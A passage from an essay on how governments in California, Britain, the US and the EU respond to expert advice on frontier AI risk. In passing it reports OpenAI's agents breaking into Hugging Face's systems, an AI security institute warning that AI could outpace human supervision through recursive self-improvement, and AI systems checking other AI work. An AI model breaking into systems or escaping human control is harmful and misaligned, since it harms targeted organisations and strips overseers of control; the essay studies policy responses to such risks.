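Rose would give the public a larger role instead of asking it to trust experts more. Citizens would choose the values and priorities, and experts would work out how to apply them, which is close to Christiano's division of labour. As evidence that consultation builds trust, he cites Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced new ways of consulting people online. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so the consultations can't explain the whole rise.

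### California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and asked three experts to help California develop a better approach. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited.

The experts' working group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had supported the bill. The group took no position on any bill and summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Since experts disagreed about how likely the worst harms were, it favoured policies that would produce better evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose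 more.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table compares the law with the group's main principles.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of companies' safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | How developers acquire their training data |
| Evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | A duty to use one, and the legal protection |
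| Protection for whistleblowers | New protection for employees who work on the gravest risks | New protection for other staff |
| Reports of harm after release | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | Less serious harms |
| Thresholds that can change over time | A state department recommends updates every year | Any change without a new law |

The law and the advice match closely, but some of the overlap would have existed anyway. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, included whistleblower protections in February 2025, before the group had published a draft. In July, a few weeks after the final version, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which is better evidence that the advice made a difference.

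Legislators were less willing to require outside checks on the companies. The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before the final vote. SB 53 therefore reflects the "trust" in the group's motto more than the "verify". California returned to auditing in 2026 with SB 813, which also does not make audits compulsory.

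Newsom used this advice more than he deferred to it. He had rejected the stronger bill before he consulted the experts, and principles that aren't tied to a particular bill are easy to follow selectively. Still, the working group's principles gave Newsom and Wiener, who had been on opposite sides in 2024, something they could both accept a year later. Neither had to change his mind about how likely a catastrophe was, because disclosure makes sense both to people who are worried about AI and to people who want proof of the danger first.

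### Britain before the letter

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which urges the party to keep its promise, says the government had not introduced a bill to do so by December 2025. It blames competing priorities and suggests making AISI the regulator.

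The government had plenty of evidence. In the same month, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the first rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the second, more than five times. AISI had deliberately made no policy recommendations, so ministers could have accepted all these figures without acting on them.

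In September, after AI researchers warned of catastrophe, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. A government spokesperson replied that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. One risk of setting up an advisory body is that ministers can point to it when asked for binding rules, even though it has no power to impose them.

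In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter of 4 September published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and what companies had to report after such an incident.

Narayan's speech of 12 October went a little further. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans gave nobody a new power. She also told ITPro that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services. In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent might not. A few days before the speech, Breese (2026), in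 *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 18 November the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave ministers much more specific advice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it isn't a regulator and can't guarantee action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. The MPs wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide which risks to accept. They also want the government to have the power to act on the expert advice it receives.

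### The letter to the Prime Minister

In the last week of November a cyber attack forced some services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, offline. On 29 November AISI's directors sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if development continued as it was going, AI could advance faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. Burnham quoted this conclusion the next day to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other House of Commons committees.

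Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarised the evidence in the letter. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now oversees almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors saw a danger even if people remain involved, because if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems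 check them. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own assessments, as the directors acknowledged. A prime minister who takes the letter on trust is therefore indirectly trusting Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have reasons to want their products to look powerful. The directors also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

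The warning will be hard to check in time. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors thought that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders may learn late what those models can do. A government that waits for confirmation could therefore act only after the self-improvement it hopes to prevent has begun. But a warning that requires no visible signs is easy to make, so the directors' admission of uncertainty matters more here than it would in a report on test scores.

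Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, so MPs could read the advice on the day he used it. This is better practice than quoting from a private briefing. But the letter supported his announcement, and publishing one that embarrassed him would be better evidence of his attitude to advice.

### What Burnham did about it

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Britain's response. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact's four principles would be that people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

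These principles overlap with what the MPs had recommended twelve days earlier, but the announcement contained few new obligations.

| Gap identified by the MPs | Response on 30 November |
|---|---|
| No legal right of access to models | Burnham asked companies to work with AISI |
| No independent check on safety claims | A principle for the proposed compact |
| No compulsory reporting of AI incidents | A pending bill requires essential services and some technology firms to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours; prompt reporting by AI developers is a principle for the compact |
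| No power to restrict or halt a release | Nothing |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so it may still accept more of these recommendations. But for now, AI developers have almost the same legal duties as before the letter. As Polo had feared, the reporting rules apply mainly to the organisations that AI might attack.

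AISI may share some responsibility for this. According to Inc. Russia, the directors promised to publish, within weeks, draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk. Burnham asked the companies to cooperate on new standards, which is roughly what his advisers had offered him. Even if he had wanted to defer to his advisers completely, he would have had no recommendation for a law to follow.

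It is harder to say whether he acted because of the advice or the attack. The Financial Times thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The journalist Tom Ough credited the attack and the letter together with changing that. Burnham had already telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. He had also been talking to AISI that week, so he may have known what the advice would be.

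The attack and the letter concerned different dangers. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and he told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a good reason to improve the government's computer security, and he ordered a review of every department's defences. But it is hardly evidence that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The attack probably still made MPs and ministers more willing to listen to the letter's warning.

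Burnham seems to have deferred to AISI much more in belief than in action. He repeated its judgment that AI might outrun human control, including the words "highly uncertain", although his own phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", sounded more confident. Without the attack he might have done even less, since a year of published figures on AI's progress in cyber tasks had produced no comparable announcement. The extent of his deference will be clearer when AISI or Parliament recommends something that the companies or the Treasury would dislike.

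### Washington

President Trump wrote on social media in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This goes further than the usual case for keeping decisions with elected politicians, who still need facts from somebody. It would also leave voters deferring to the president's judgement of technology they can't examine, without an independent body to tell them whether he had the facts right.

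The voluntary pact on self-policing that followed later in September may have been a concession to people who wanted something done, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. But Anthropic itself decided to delay and for how long, and a competitor could decide not to delay at all.

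The administration has been much firmer about particular incidents. In June it temporarily banned foreign access to two of Anthropic's models because of a report of a flaw in one model's safeguards. This was far stronger than anything Britain has imposed on a developer, even though the administration says it dislikes guardrails. The US government may therefore be quicker than Britain's to act once it sees a specific threat to national security, but less interested in general warnings.

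Because CAISSI's findings are now private, outsiders, including members of Congress, can't tell how much expert advice influenced any of this. Officials may be following the findings carefully or ignoring them. Judging by the public evidence, the administration has reacted to incidents and otherwise preferred to rely on the companies and its own judgement.

### Brussels

On 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement on AI. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* argues that traditional guardrails no longer suffice. It calls on the EU to enforce the AI Act properly, avoid weakening existing law, and develop the means to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign powers that build them.

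They recommended letting low-risk uses of AI spread faster, while requiring stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. This resembles the earlier argument that a government can take cheap, reversible precautions on weaker evidence, but applies it to uses of AI instead of government precautions. The recommendation leaves the Commission to decide which uses belong in each group, which depends on values as well as facts.

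The statement was only two weeks old at the end of November, and the Commission could easily accept most of it. The Commission already enforces the AI Act, and in October its AI Office put questions from the EU's Scientific Panel to OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict enforcement would therefore look like deference even if officials had always intended it. The advice against weakening existing law is a better test, because companies and foreign governments may offer the EU something valuable in return for looser rules. If the Commission refused such an offer and gave the two groups' reasons, their advice would probably have mattered.
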